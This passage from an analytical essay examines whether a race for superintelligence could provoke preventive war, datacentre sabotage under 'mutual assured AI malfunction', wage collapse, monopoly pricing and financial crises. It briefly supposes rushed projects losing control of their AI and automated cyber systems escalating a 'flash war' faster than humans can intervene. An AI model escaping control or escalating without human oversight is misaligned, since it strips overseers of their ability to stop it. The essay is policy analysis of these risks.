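The strikes damaged the sites but also led Iran to restrict international inspections, and inspectors could no longer confirm where the enriched uranium was. The fear that had prompted the strikes remained, and in February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in a much larger campaign. The same could happen after an attack on an AI project, because its owner would have good reason to rebuild in secret.

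### Counting rivalries

In *Destined for War* (2017), Harvard political scientist Graham Allison identified 16 cases over the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war.

Allison's cases do not establish that such rivalries have a 75% chance of war, because he chose them himself. Critics such as the political scientist Steve Chan object to how he selected and classified them. Rivalries that stayed peaceful are easy to overlook because historians write less about them, and adding eight to his list would lower the share that ended in war to half. Some of the peaceful cases he did include are also doubtful. One is Germany's rise within Europe after 1990, when nobody expected it to fight Britain or France.

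The wars on Allison's list also don't all have the same cause. He treats Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 as rising powers challenging Britain and the United States. But German leaders also feared being overtaken by Russia, and Japan attacked because it expected to become weaker. These two wars are evidence that changes in power are dangerous, but not that a ruling power usually attacks a rising one.

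Both of Allison's cases that began after 1945 ended peacefully. Two cases are weak evidence, and only the Cold War involved a serious danger of war. Still, the peaceful outcomes fit the model's prediction that states fight less when war would harm them more. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so the Cold War is a better guide to a contest between them than the sixteenth-century wars among Allison's cases.

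### Size, speed and visibility

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, argues that the commitment problem creates a significant risk of war before any state develops a superintelligence. The shift in power could be larger than in these historical cases. Germany expected Russia to grow stronger, but a country facing a rival's decisive strategic advantage might expect to be unable to resist at all. In the two-period example, its chance of winning would fall to zero.

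A large advantage has not been enough to cause war by itself. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly, partly because its weapons could not guarantee victory. States were more willing to fight when they also feared for their survival or their place among the great powers, and thought they would lose their chance to act if they waited. What they believed mattered more than whether it was true. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state might attack because it feared an AI-enabled first strike, even if such a strike were impossible.

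A faster shift in power could make war either more or less likely. In Powell's model, a rapid shift makes war more attractive because it leaves less time for concessions. But a government also needs time to notice the shift, agree on what it means and prepare an attack. Germany worried about Russia for years, and American officials debated China's bomb for more than three years. If a rival's AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence in a few months, the chance to attack might pass before a government had decided what to do. War may therefore be most likely when a shift is fast enough to alarm a government but still leaves it time to act.

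Sarah Kreps, who also studied attacks on nuclear programmes with Fuhrmann, argues in the same collection that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close the others are to AGI. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer because states would share a clearer picture of the risks. The history of China's bomb is a reason to doubt that speed would help. The Kennedy administration was most interested in attacking China's nuclear programme before anyone had carefully studied the consequences, and with more time, officials learned that they could tolerate a Chinese bomb. Openness is easier to defend, provided that what it reveals is reassuring. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor even though Iraq had let inspectors in.

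AI would also be harder to inspect than a nuclear programme. Satellite images can show a large datacentre, but not whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design weapons. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two more contributors to the collection, point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. Checking for military use would require access to a country's economic and military secrets. This would make it difficult to meet Debs and Monteiro's condition for peace, that rivals can see the investment. A company's project would be even harder to interpret, because foreign governments might not know whether the company's own government controlled it.

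The comparison with nuclear programmes is also weak because AI becomes useful in stages, while a nuclear programme gives a country no new weapon until it builds its first bomb, which can take years. A rival might therefore never see a clear point at which to attack, such as the fuelling of a reactor. It might also believe it could still catch up by copying, which would make waiting more attractive than it was for Japan.

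All peacetime strikes on nuclear programmes hit countries that had no nuclear weapons. American officers in the 1950s and Soviet leaders in 1969 considered attacking nuclear powers, but neither country did. The two countries that lead in AI both have nuclear weapons, so an open attack by one on the other's datacentres would risk far more than Israel risked by bombing Osirak. Hacking or sabotage might seem much less risky, especially if the attacker expected that nobody could prove who did it.

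## Would rivals attack an AI project before it succeeded?

A government that believed a rival was about to gain sole control of superintelligence would probably try to sabotage the project, starting with spies and hackers. Missile strikes on datacentres in a nuclear-armed country are much less likely, because the attacker would risk nuclear war for a delay of uncertain length.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

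Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this kind of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could still destroy the other after suffering a surprise attack. Under MAIM, a state that tries to get sole control of superintelligence can expect other states to disable its project. They have a reason to do this because a state that controls a superintelligence may dominate them, and a superintelligence that its owner can't control may endanger everyone.

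Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the world, because states have both the means and strong reasons to sabotage such a project. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacentres too large and hot to bury easily. They add that security at most AI companies is lax, and that a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agrees about security. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he cites a study that found the leading companies were years away from reliably defending themselves against sophisticated state hackers.

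The sabotage could start mildly and become more severe. Spies would find out what the rival was doing. An insider or a hacker might then secretly spoil a training run, so that the finished model performed poorly and its developers didn't know why. If that failed, the attacker could openly hack the datacentre or its power supply, and then bomb the datacentre if hacking failed too. As a last resort, the attacker could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

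They also argue that governments should make MAIM more stable. Rivals could discuss in advance which activities would provoke sabotage and how severe it would be, and let inspectors check what their datacentres were doing. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that sabotage became impossible, which might mean stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity. A government might even build datacentres far from towns and military bases, so that an attack killed fewer people.

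The advice about cybersecurity is risky. A datacentre that Chinese intelligence can break into may also be open to criminals, and anyone who gets in might steal the model as well as sabotage it.

### Delaney's estimate

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney splits the argument into three premises and assigns each a probability. He assumes that the United States is ahead and that China has to decide whether to attack. The same reasoning would apply with the roles reversed, and might apply even more to Russia, which has little hope of catching up in AI.

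He sees a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. Chinese spies can probably follow American projects closely, and an intelligence explosion lasting months or years would give them time to notice it. But many influential people in China doubt that today's type of AI can become superintelligent. Chinese leaders may also trust their nuclear weapons to protect them, as Fearon thinks they should.

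If China did expect to lose nearly all its power, Delaney thinks there is a 60% chance that it would attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months. An American promise of restraint would face the commitment problem, since nobody could enforce it afterwards. As a remedy, he considers having the United States train its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any attempt to build an AI without that rule. China would have to inspect the model's training to believe this, and Delaney doubts that the United States would agree to limit itself this way. China might still decide not to attack because it feared retaliation, or because it expected to stay only a few months behind, as its best open-weight model is now.

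If China did attack, he thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. But backing down might look weak, and American leaders might think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

If China were three months behind the United States in AI and delayed the American project by six months, it would end up three months ahead. The United States could hardly accept that, so Delaney thinks a settlement would be more likely if China also agreed to slow its own AI work.

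Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. The same figures also give the chances of the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose nearly all its power | 30% |
| China expects this but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 17% |

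Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. But by his definition, that delay has already happened once China acts, so the chance of a delay should be 42%. The other 17% deserves as much attention as the 25%, because it covers the cases in which two nuclear powers are in open conflict and neither has given way.

China's expectations affect the 25% estimate least. If China were certain to expect to lose power, the estimate would rise to 36%, compared with 42% if China were certain to act or if the United States were certain to back down. The American response matters most in practice because it also influences whether China acts. If the United States were only 30% likely to back down, and China therefore only 40% likely to act, the estimate would fall to about 8%. If the United States were 80% likely to back down, and China therefore 75% likely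 to act, it would rise to 42%. Delaney recognises this connection but treats the premises as largely independent when he multiplies them.

The calculation also leaves out the case in which MAIM works best as a deterrent. If the United States expected sabotage and never tried to race ahead, China would have no need to attack.

### Could the threat work?

A threat works poorly if nobody knows what will trigger it. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) criticised MAIM soon after its publication, partly because AI research offers no obvious threshold for an attack. The leading project could add chips and automate research a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

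Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully autonomous AI research, with a huge number of AIs designing the next generation, would be a clear enough red line. They also say a vague threat can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could lead to a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threat.

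But hardly anyone gains by getting close to the generals' line, whereas AI companies gain a great deal by automating as much research as they can. A company could keep a few people to approve its AI's decisions and then deny that the research was fully autonomous. Rivals would have to decide how much human involvement was enough, and they might well disagree.

Rivals would also have to find out what was happening inside the company. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that autonomous research might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that poor information would be dangerous in a race with or without MAIM. Inspections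 could improve that information.

MAIM did not create the problem of poor information, but poor information does more harm when governments have attack plans ready and expect to use them. A company might exaggerate its progress to impress investors, and a foreign government might believe it. Even several months may not be enough time to decide carefully, as the long American debate over China's bomb suggests.

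The leader could also try to protect its computers from attack by putting them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues think that burying the largest datacentres would take years longer and cost far more than building them above ground, and that rivals could sabotage the construction. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state that did this while refusing to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions. Yet a company that only wanted to keep thieves out would take many of the same precautions, so protection is weak evidence of a bid for dominance.

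Spreading the computers out may protect them better than burying them. Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. An attacker might not have to hit them all, because a very large training run may depend on a few sites. But once a model exists, its owner can run copies in many places, and an intelligence explosion would depend on those copies doing research, so an attack after training might come too late.

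Rehman and his co-authors also ask why the threat of sabotage would make any state stop. A state that gives up its project is certain to lose it, while a state that continues loses it only if the sabotage succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals can make continuing less worthwhile by targeting the riskiest research methods, forcing the leading state to spend money on defences and threatening more severe sabotage. This might slow the leading state and push it towards safer methods, even if it never gave up.

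The most serious objection to MAIM is that sabotage could lead to nuclear war. Mazarr and his co-authors warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other with near-paranoid intensity. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute this danger to the AI race. Without MAIM, they argue, a country such as Russia might start a preventive war once it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' AI. They say MAIM lets states show growing alarm through limited sabotage and negotiate before anyone fires a missile.

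This is a fair defence of the idea that some conflict is likely anyway, but it relies on sabotage both to delay a project and to warn its owner to stop, and these aims work against each other. A hack that nobody notices may slow a project down, but it cannot warn the owner. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM works even if the victim can't tell who attacked. Sabotage can still delay a project in that case, but it fails as a warning, because a government that blamed the wrong country, or a faulty cooling system, would not know whom to negotiate with.

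Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. That comparison now gives MAIM less support, because the 2025 strikes left Iran's nuclear program harder to inspect and did not prevent a second war.

### Datacentres attacked in 2026

Datacentres became military targets in 2026. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began their new campaign against Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Banking and payment services failed, according to Kahn (2026). Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, which also reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies datacentres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of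 that size.

In mid-September, one of the damaged sites in the Emirates and the one in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). That month, Tangermann (2026) reported in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that some customers had permanently lost data.

In October, Ukrainian drones disabled three datacentres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's datacentres, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. One Ukrainian attack that month knocked out parts of Russia's largest datacentre, which uses 63 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*.

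These attacks support the claim that datacentres are easy to damage. Drones put two of Amazon's sites largely out of use for more than six months, and six months is the length of delay in Delaney's definition. But closing a site for six months doesn't necessarily delay a whole company by that long. Amazon told its customers to move their data to other regions, and a leading AI company could move some of its work in the same way.

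A company that concentrated its computers in one place would lose more in an attack. The Emirates plan a complex that would use 5 gigawatts, about 80 times as much power as Russia's largest datacentre. OpenAI was due to be its first tenant but had not signed a lease by September. If the threat of drones keeps the largest datacentres away from war zones, more of them may be built in the United States and China, where attacking them would be far more dangerous.

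Ukraine's attacks are also mildly reassuring about the risk of nuclear escalation. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, hit datacentres inside Russia, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear weapon. But the two countries had already been bombing each other for years, and a Chinese missile landing in Texas in peacetime would be a much greater shock.

None of the attackers was trying to stop a bid for superintelligence, so the attacks are better evidence of what would happen to AI projects in a war that had started for another reason. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, notes that in a war over Taiwan, China or the United States might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or army. Delaney similarly argues that China would be more willing to strike American datacentres if the two countries were already fighting, because such strikes would seem less outlandish then.

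### What leaders believe about AI

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for peace than how fast it arrives or what it turns out to do. Beliefs also mattered in a 2025 exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, in which participants discussed how the United States should respond if China might reach AGI first. Those who believed the first country to get there would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. They also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether such an advantage was real.

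Chinese leaders may not believe in it. Mueller suggests they might be content to let the Americans get to AGI first, steal or copy what they can, and then put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If those accounts are right, 70% is currently too high a probability for Delaney's first premise. A dramatic breakthrough could quickly change Chinese leaders' minds, which would leave little time to reassure them.

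Sarah Kreps thinks uncertainty causes most of the danger, and she would welcome a faster, more open race. She wants companies to publish test results and reveal roughly how much computing power they use, while keeping their methods secret. She also hopes AGI could help by forecasting how each side would react in a crisis. Governments and companies could build separate simulations but run them under shared rules, so that nobody had to trust a rival's simulation.

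She admits that a state that reveals its progress could fall behind one that hides it. Her argument also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would leave time to develop the shared simulations and learn to trust them. AI has improved so fast since she wrote that governments may have to do without them.

Brundage worries instead about speed. He predicted in the same collection that by the end of 2027, AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He points out that the Cold War's rules for avoiding nuclear war developed over many years, whereas AI could change the military balance within weeks or months. Competition also gives companies a reason to neglect safety, and the three leading ones had policies that let them relax their safeguards if others did.

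He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to one another so quickly that they do serious harm before people can intervene. This is a particular problem for MAIM, which relies on each act of sabotage giving the other side time to think. If AI systems handled both attack and defence in cyberspace, they might escalate from sabotaging a training run to attacking a power grid before either president knew.

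Kreps and Brundage disagree about speed, but both want rivals to see more of each other's work. In another chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for instance by running it on separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or stay in profitable markets. Separating the two kinds of AI could reduce false alarms about weapons, but it would do less to reduce fear of an intelligence explosion. AI that improves AI has both military and civilian uses, so a rival might fear it even on plainly civilian hardware.

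### Why both sides might choose sabotage

Two countries could end up sabotaging each other even though both would prefer not to. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the model, cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage.

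The numbers below are only illustrative. They show what one country gets in each case, and the other country faces the same choices.

| | Neither sabotages | Only this country does | Only the rival does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared danger | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared danger costing both sides 2 whenever anyone sabotages | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

In the first row, each country is better off choosing sabotage whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival refrains, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival sabotages too. Both countries therefore choose sabotage and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had refrained.

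The second row adds a danger that harms both countries. For example, sabotage might drive research into secret laboratories, where a hurried team could lose control of its AI. A country now does better by cooperating if it trusts its rival (3 rather than 2), but it still does better by attacking if it expects an attack (−1 rather than −2). Game theorists call this a trust dilemma.

Root likewise finds that shared dangers, including misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. In his model, the contest becomes less stable if AI produces "wonder weapons", if countries can strike first, or if the game is repeated. The effect of repetition is surprising, because it often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating. It may help less here because a country with a decisive lead no longer needs to fear punishment.

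Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman also describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that the main reason to race, the decisive strategic advantage a government expects from owning superintelligence, is also the main reason not to. A rival that expects the same advantage has good reason to attack before the project succeeds. A hurried project is also more likely to lose control of its AI, and a government that won might gain so much power that its own citizens could no longer hold it to account.

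The argument is persuasive against an open race between two governments that share this belief. It is weaker if only one government holds the belief, because that government might expect to win before its rival saw any need to attack. The argument also doesn't solve the trust dilemma. Even if both sides understood that cooperation was better, each would need to see that the other was cooperating, so cooperation depends heavily on what inspectors can verify.

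### Protecting AI projects instead

Mazarr would replace threats of sabotage with restraint and better defences. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and would watch each other closely. The United States would also keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind, disperse and protect its datacentres, and prepare the rest of society for attacks that use AI. He argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because it relies on both sides being able to gain from striking first, the very condition whose absence kept the peace.

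The promise is the weakest part of this plan, because a country that expected to be helpless in six months would have little reason to keep it. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not be enough. He relies more on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually, and sooner in some fields than in others, so that no country ever faces sudden defeat. If he is right, states would have little reason to attack and his plan could work well. But in a rapid intelligence explosion, the plan would protect the leader's project just when everyone else most wanted to stop it.

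Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. They would have the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster however the race went. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down, and it has the advantage of not depending on a forecast of takeoff speed. But new weapons may appear faster than anyone can build defences against them, especially if the rival has the better AI.

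Protection is also expensive. Mueller points out in his earlier chapter that a country pays for most defences in advance, and that an attacker can then choose a target that remains unprotected. Even good defences may not discourage an attacker if trying costs almost nothing, as with some hacks.

Threatening to retaliate is cheaper, but it deters missile strikes better than secret sabotage, because the victim has to know whom to punish. Even a threat to destroy the attacker's datacentres might not deter an attack, because a country losing the race might willingly give up its own AI industry if the leader lost a better one.

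The remaining option is to offer rewards. The United States could share technology with China, or deliberately leave some of its own datacentres vulnerable so that China felt less need to attack them early. Mueller thinks such offers would currently work better with other countries than between these two, because neither has much faith in the other's intentions. He also notes that reputations change slowly, so a government that had spent years promising to win the race could not reassure its rivals with one speech.

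Hendrycks and Mazarr therefore give opposite advice about the same datacentres, and who is right depends partly on who attacks. MAIM assumes that followers attack the leader, but Mueller points out that a country that already had AGI might attack its followers to keep its advantage. With much better hacking AI, it could probably disable their projects more easily than they could disable its own. Followers whose datacentres were open to sabotage would then be defenceless against the country they needed to catch up with.

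## What economic shocks could such a lead cause?

Advanced AI could push down wages and shrink tax revenue even if many companies competed to sell it. One company could make enormous profits for years only if its rivals couldn't catch up. A financial crisis could start in several ways, for example if one company suddenly pulled far ahead of rivals that had borrowed heavily.

### How wages could rise and then fall

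New machines have usually raised wages in the long run because they let each worker produce more. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, explain how AI could reverse this. Their model divides all work into small tasks, and machines gradually become able to do harder ones. The economy needs every kind of task, so people's work stays scarce and valuable as long as only people can do some of them. But each time machines take over a task, the people who did it have to compete for the remaining tasks.

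Investment in capital, such as computers and factories, helps workers. More machines do more of the automated tasks, so firms need more people for the rest. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, the wage is

w = 0.5 (1 − a)² / (a²/K + (1 − a)²)²

where a is the share of tasks that machines can do and K is the amount of capital per worker. Once a passes K / (K + 1), people's work is no longer scarce compared with machines, and a worker earns only as much as a machine that does the same work, which is 0.5.

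The table sets output and wages at 100 for an economy in which machines can do 60% of tasks and K is 4.6, Korinek and Suh's starting value.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Wage with twice the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 | 82 | 90 |
| 60% | 100 | 100 | 143 |
| 70% | 121 | 83 | 156 |
| 80% | 133 | 44 | 118 |
| 90% | 133 | 35 | 37 |
| 100% | 133 | 35 | 35 |

If capital stays the same, wages peak when machines can do about 58% of tasks. When machines can do 80%, output is a third higher than at 60%, but wages have fallen by more than half. Doubling the capital would more than make up for that fall. Once machines can do every task, doubling the capital makes no difference to wages, because an employer can always use a machine instead of a worker.

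Korinek and Suh simulated four paths for automation. In the first, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and wages and output grow much as they have in rich countries over the past century. If machines learn every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the last tasks are automated. If they need only five years, the collapse comes after about three. In the fourth, machines quickly learn many tasks but some hard ones remain. Wages collapse at first, then start to recover around the ninth year, when investment has caught up. Wages can therefore fall even if machines never learn to do everything, as *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) points out.

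These results depend on how fast the AI improves, not on who owns it, so an intelligence explosion in one company could make wages fall sooner. In the model, wages could keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests. Wages could also fall even if some tasks always needed people, because a shortage of land or minerals could limit investment.

### Jobs in 2025 and 2026

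AI's clearest effect on employment so far is on young people looking for their first jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied American payroll records up to September 2025. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones. The paper's August 2026 revision, which uses records up to June 2026, puts the gap at 19%.

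Employers created this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the revision finds no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Employment fell mostly where AI replaces people's work, and stayed flat or rose where AI mainly helps them do it.

The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and his colleagues exclude technology firms or account for rising interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, and part of it appeared before generative AI. It is also larger in their payroll records than in national surveys. They rightly call it an early indicator, not proof that AI caused the decline.

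Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used one of those national surveys and found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026. They got the same result when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one. Both studies could be right, since a graduate who can't get a programming job may work in a shop instead, and would then not count as unemployed.

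Evidence from France is similar. In October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. But they found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI heavily and other firms.

The wider American job market was weak in November 2026 but far from collapse. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that the economy lost 6,000 jobs that month, but unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the workforce shrank by 1 million over the year, which makes the fall in unemployment less encouraging. Hourly pay rose by 3% while prices rose by 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought slightly less. This drop in buying power is weak evidence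 about AI, since war in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices.

A healthy job market today is weak evidence that wages are safe. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year simulation, wages grow in the first years and later collapse, and someone looking only at pay would not see the collapse coming.

### What a monopolist could charge

If only one company could supply AI that did office work, the company could charge customers almost as much as they would otherwise pay workers. Suppose the AI costs $5,000 a year per job to run and could replace 10 million workers who earn $100,000 a year, 20 million who earn $60,000 and 40 million who earn $25,000. The table compares three ways of selling it, assuming wages don't change.

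| | Price per job | Jobs replaced | AI companies' profit | Customers' saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several equally good suppliers | $5,000 | 70 million | About zero | $2.85 trillion |
| One supplier, same price for everyone | Just under $60,000 | 30 million | $1.65 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| One supplier, different price for each job | Just under the worker's pay | 70 million | $2.85 trillion | About zero |

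A monopolist that charged everyone the same price would make the most profit by charging just under $60,000. It would leave the 40 million lowest-paid jobs alone, because a price low enough to replace those workers would give up too much profit on the other jobs. Competition between AI companies would push the price down to $5,000 and put all 70 million jobs at risk. It would therefore protect customers much better than it would protect workers, though workers would also gain as consumers if their former employers passed on the savings.

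The monopolist's price would probably fall over time. People who lost $60,000 jobs might offer to do the same work for $30,000, and the monopolist could then charge no more than that for its AI to do it.

Even an inferior rival would limit what the leader could charge. Suppose a rival's AI could do three-quarters of a $60,000 job for $5,000. The customer would get $45,000 worth of work, a gain of $40,000. The leader's AI could do the whole job, but the customer would choose it only if it cost less than $20,000. Anyone with enough chips can run the best open-weight model at cost, so a leader could charge monopoly prices only for work that this model did badly. An intelligence explosion could greatly increase the amount of such work.

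AI could produce very high profits even without a monopoly. Korinek and Suh expect that computing power may earn very high returns while it is scarce, and only ordinary returns once companies have built enough of it. Until then, which could be a long time, much of the profit might go to chipmakers and datacentre owners, though it would be divided among more companies than under a monopoly.

### What would happen to tax revenue

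Many governments depend heavily on wage taxes. If AI lowered the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital, these governments could lose revenue even while the economy grew.

Suppose a country's income is 100. Workers get 60 and pay 30% tax, and owners of capital get 40 and pay 15%. The government collects 18 from workers and 6 from owners, or 24 in total. If workers' income falls to 20 and owners' income rises to 80, the government collects 6 from workers and 12 from owners, a total of 18.

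Now suppose 50 of the owners' 80 goes to a foreign AI company that pays no tax in the country. The government can tax only the remaining 30, so it collects 4.5 from owners and 10.5 in total.

| | Revenue | Tax rate on capital needed to collect 24 | Growth in income needed to collect 24 at the old rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers get 60, owners get 40 | 24 | 15% | None |
| Workers get 20, owners get 80 | 18 | 22.5% | 33% |
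| Workers get 20, owners get 80, and 50 of that goes abroad untaxed | 10.5 | 60% | 129% |

The fall from 24 to 18 would happen even without a single leader if thousands of local firms bought cheap AI and kept the wages they saved as profit. A government could recover the money with a moderate tax increase or a few years of fast growth, but it would probably also have to spend more on people who had lost their jobs.

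The fall to 10.5 is much harder to fix, and much more likely if one foreign company has a monopoly. With several competing suppliers, AI would be cheap and most of the profit would stay with local firms, which the government could tax. A government could tax purchases of AI instead of profits. A 10% tax on payments of 50 to the foreign company would raise 5. But a monopolist might raise its price in response, or threaten to stop selling to a country with no other supplier.

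The leader's own government would have the opposite problem. If it taxed the foreign company's 50 at 15%, it would gain 7.5. In the scenario from 80,000 Hours about the fictional company Apex AI, AI companies provide most of the US government's tax revenue by 2032. That government has enough money, but its dependence on a few taxpayers could change whose interests it serves.

### How a sudden winner could cause a financial crisis

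Technology companies have borrowed enormous sums to build datacentres before knowing who will earn enough to repay them. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is more than twice as much as in 2025, and about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. Including borrowing by chipmakers and datacentre operators, the total exceeds what the British government borrows. Dina's *‘Not everybody always wins’* (2026) reports that in October the Bank put AI debt issued so far in 2026 at about $450 billion.

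Bonds are only part of what these companies have promised to pay. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that hyperscalers' debts, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees total just over $4 trillion. Most of these obligations may cause no loss, but if the companies failed to pay even a tenth, their creditors would be short about $400 billion.

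Suppose one company released AI so much better than everyone else's that customers left its rivals within weeks. The rivals' shares would fall first, because investors would expect much lower earnings. Some rivals might then be unable to pay for the datacentres they had agreed to rent. Say a datacentre cost 100 and its owner borrowed 80 of that. If the rent it could earn fell by 30%, it would be worth about 70. The owner would lose the 20 it had invested, and the lenders would lose 10. Lenders with losses on many datacentres might stop lending to businesses that had nothing to do with AI, and some of those would fail too.

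Companies in the AI industry also finance one another, which could spread the losses further. For example, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer that uses the money to buy its chips. These sales make the chipmaker look more profitable, so it can borrow more easily. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a large customer, which puts its own lenders at risk.

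The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that this makes stress in one area more likely to spread to others. The effects had been limited until then, and the Bank judged that the British financial system had coped well. That is somewhat reassuring, but investors had only revised their expectations of AI companies' future earnings repeatedly and had not had to deal with the failure of a large AI company.

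A sudden winner might limit the damage by renting its rivals' datacentres. It would want to run as many copies of its AI as possible, and chips would be scarce. The datacentres might then keep their value even while the companies that had used them failed. This would help less if the leader's AI soon designed chips that made the old ones obsolete.

Shareholders would also be better protected than lenders. An investor with shares in every AI company would lose on most of them but might gain more on the winner. A lender to all of them would get no extra payment from the winner to cover the losers' unpaid debts.

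A crisis could also happen without a sudden winner. If several companies stayed level and competed hard, AI might become so cheap that none of them could repay its debts. The same could happen if AI improved more slowly than investors expected. The November warning is therefore good evidence that the system is fragile, but it is little help in judging how likely one company is to break away.

The larger the leader's share of the market, the more financial firms a single failure could disrupt. The Bank warns that common technologies and providers are connecting these firms more closely. If most banks relied on one company's AI to approve payments and detect fraud, an outage or hack could stop them all at once. Banks that used several suppliers would be safer, provided those suppliers didn't all depend on the same datacentres.

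Governments might also be short of money when a crisis came. According to the Bank, public debts are rising around the world relative to national income, which leaves governments less able to respond to shocks. Investment in AI may be making this worse by raising interest rates. For a government with debts equal to a year's national income, a rise of two percentage points in interest rates would eventually cost 2% of national income a year. In the tax example, the government would have to pay this from revenue that had already fallen from 24% to 18% of national income.

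### What the published scenarios assume

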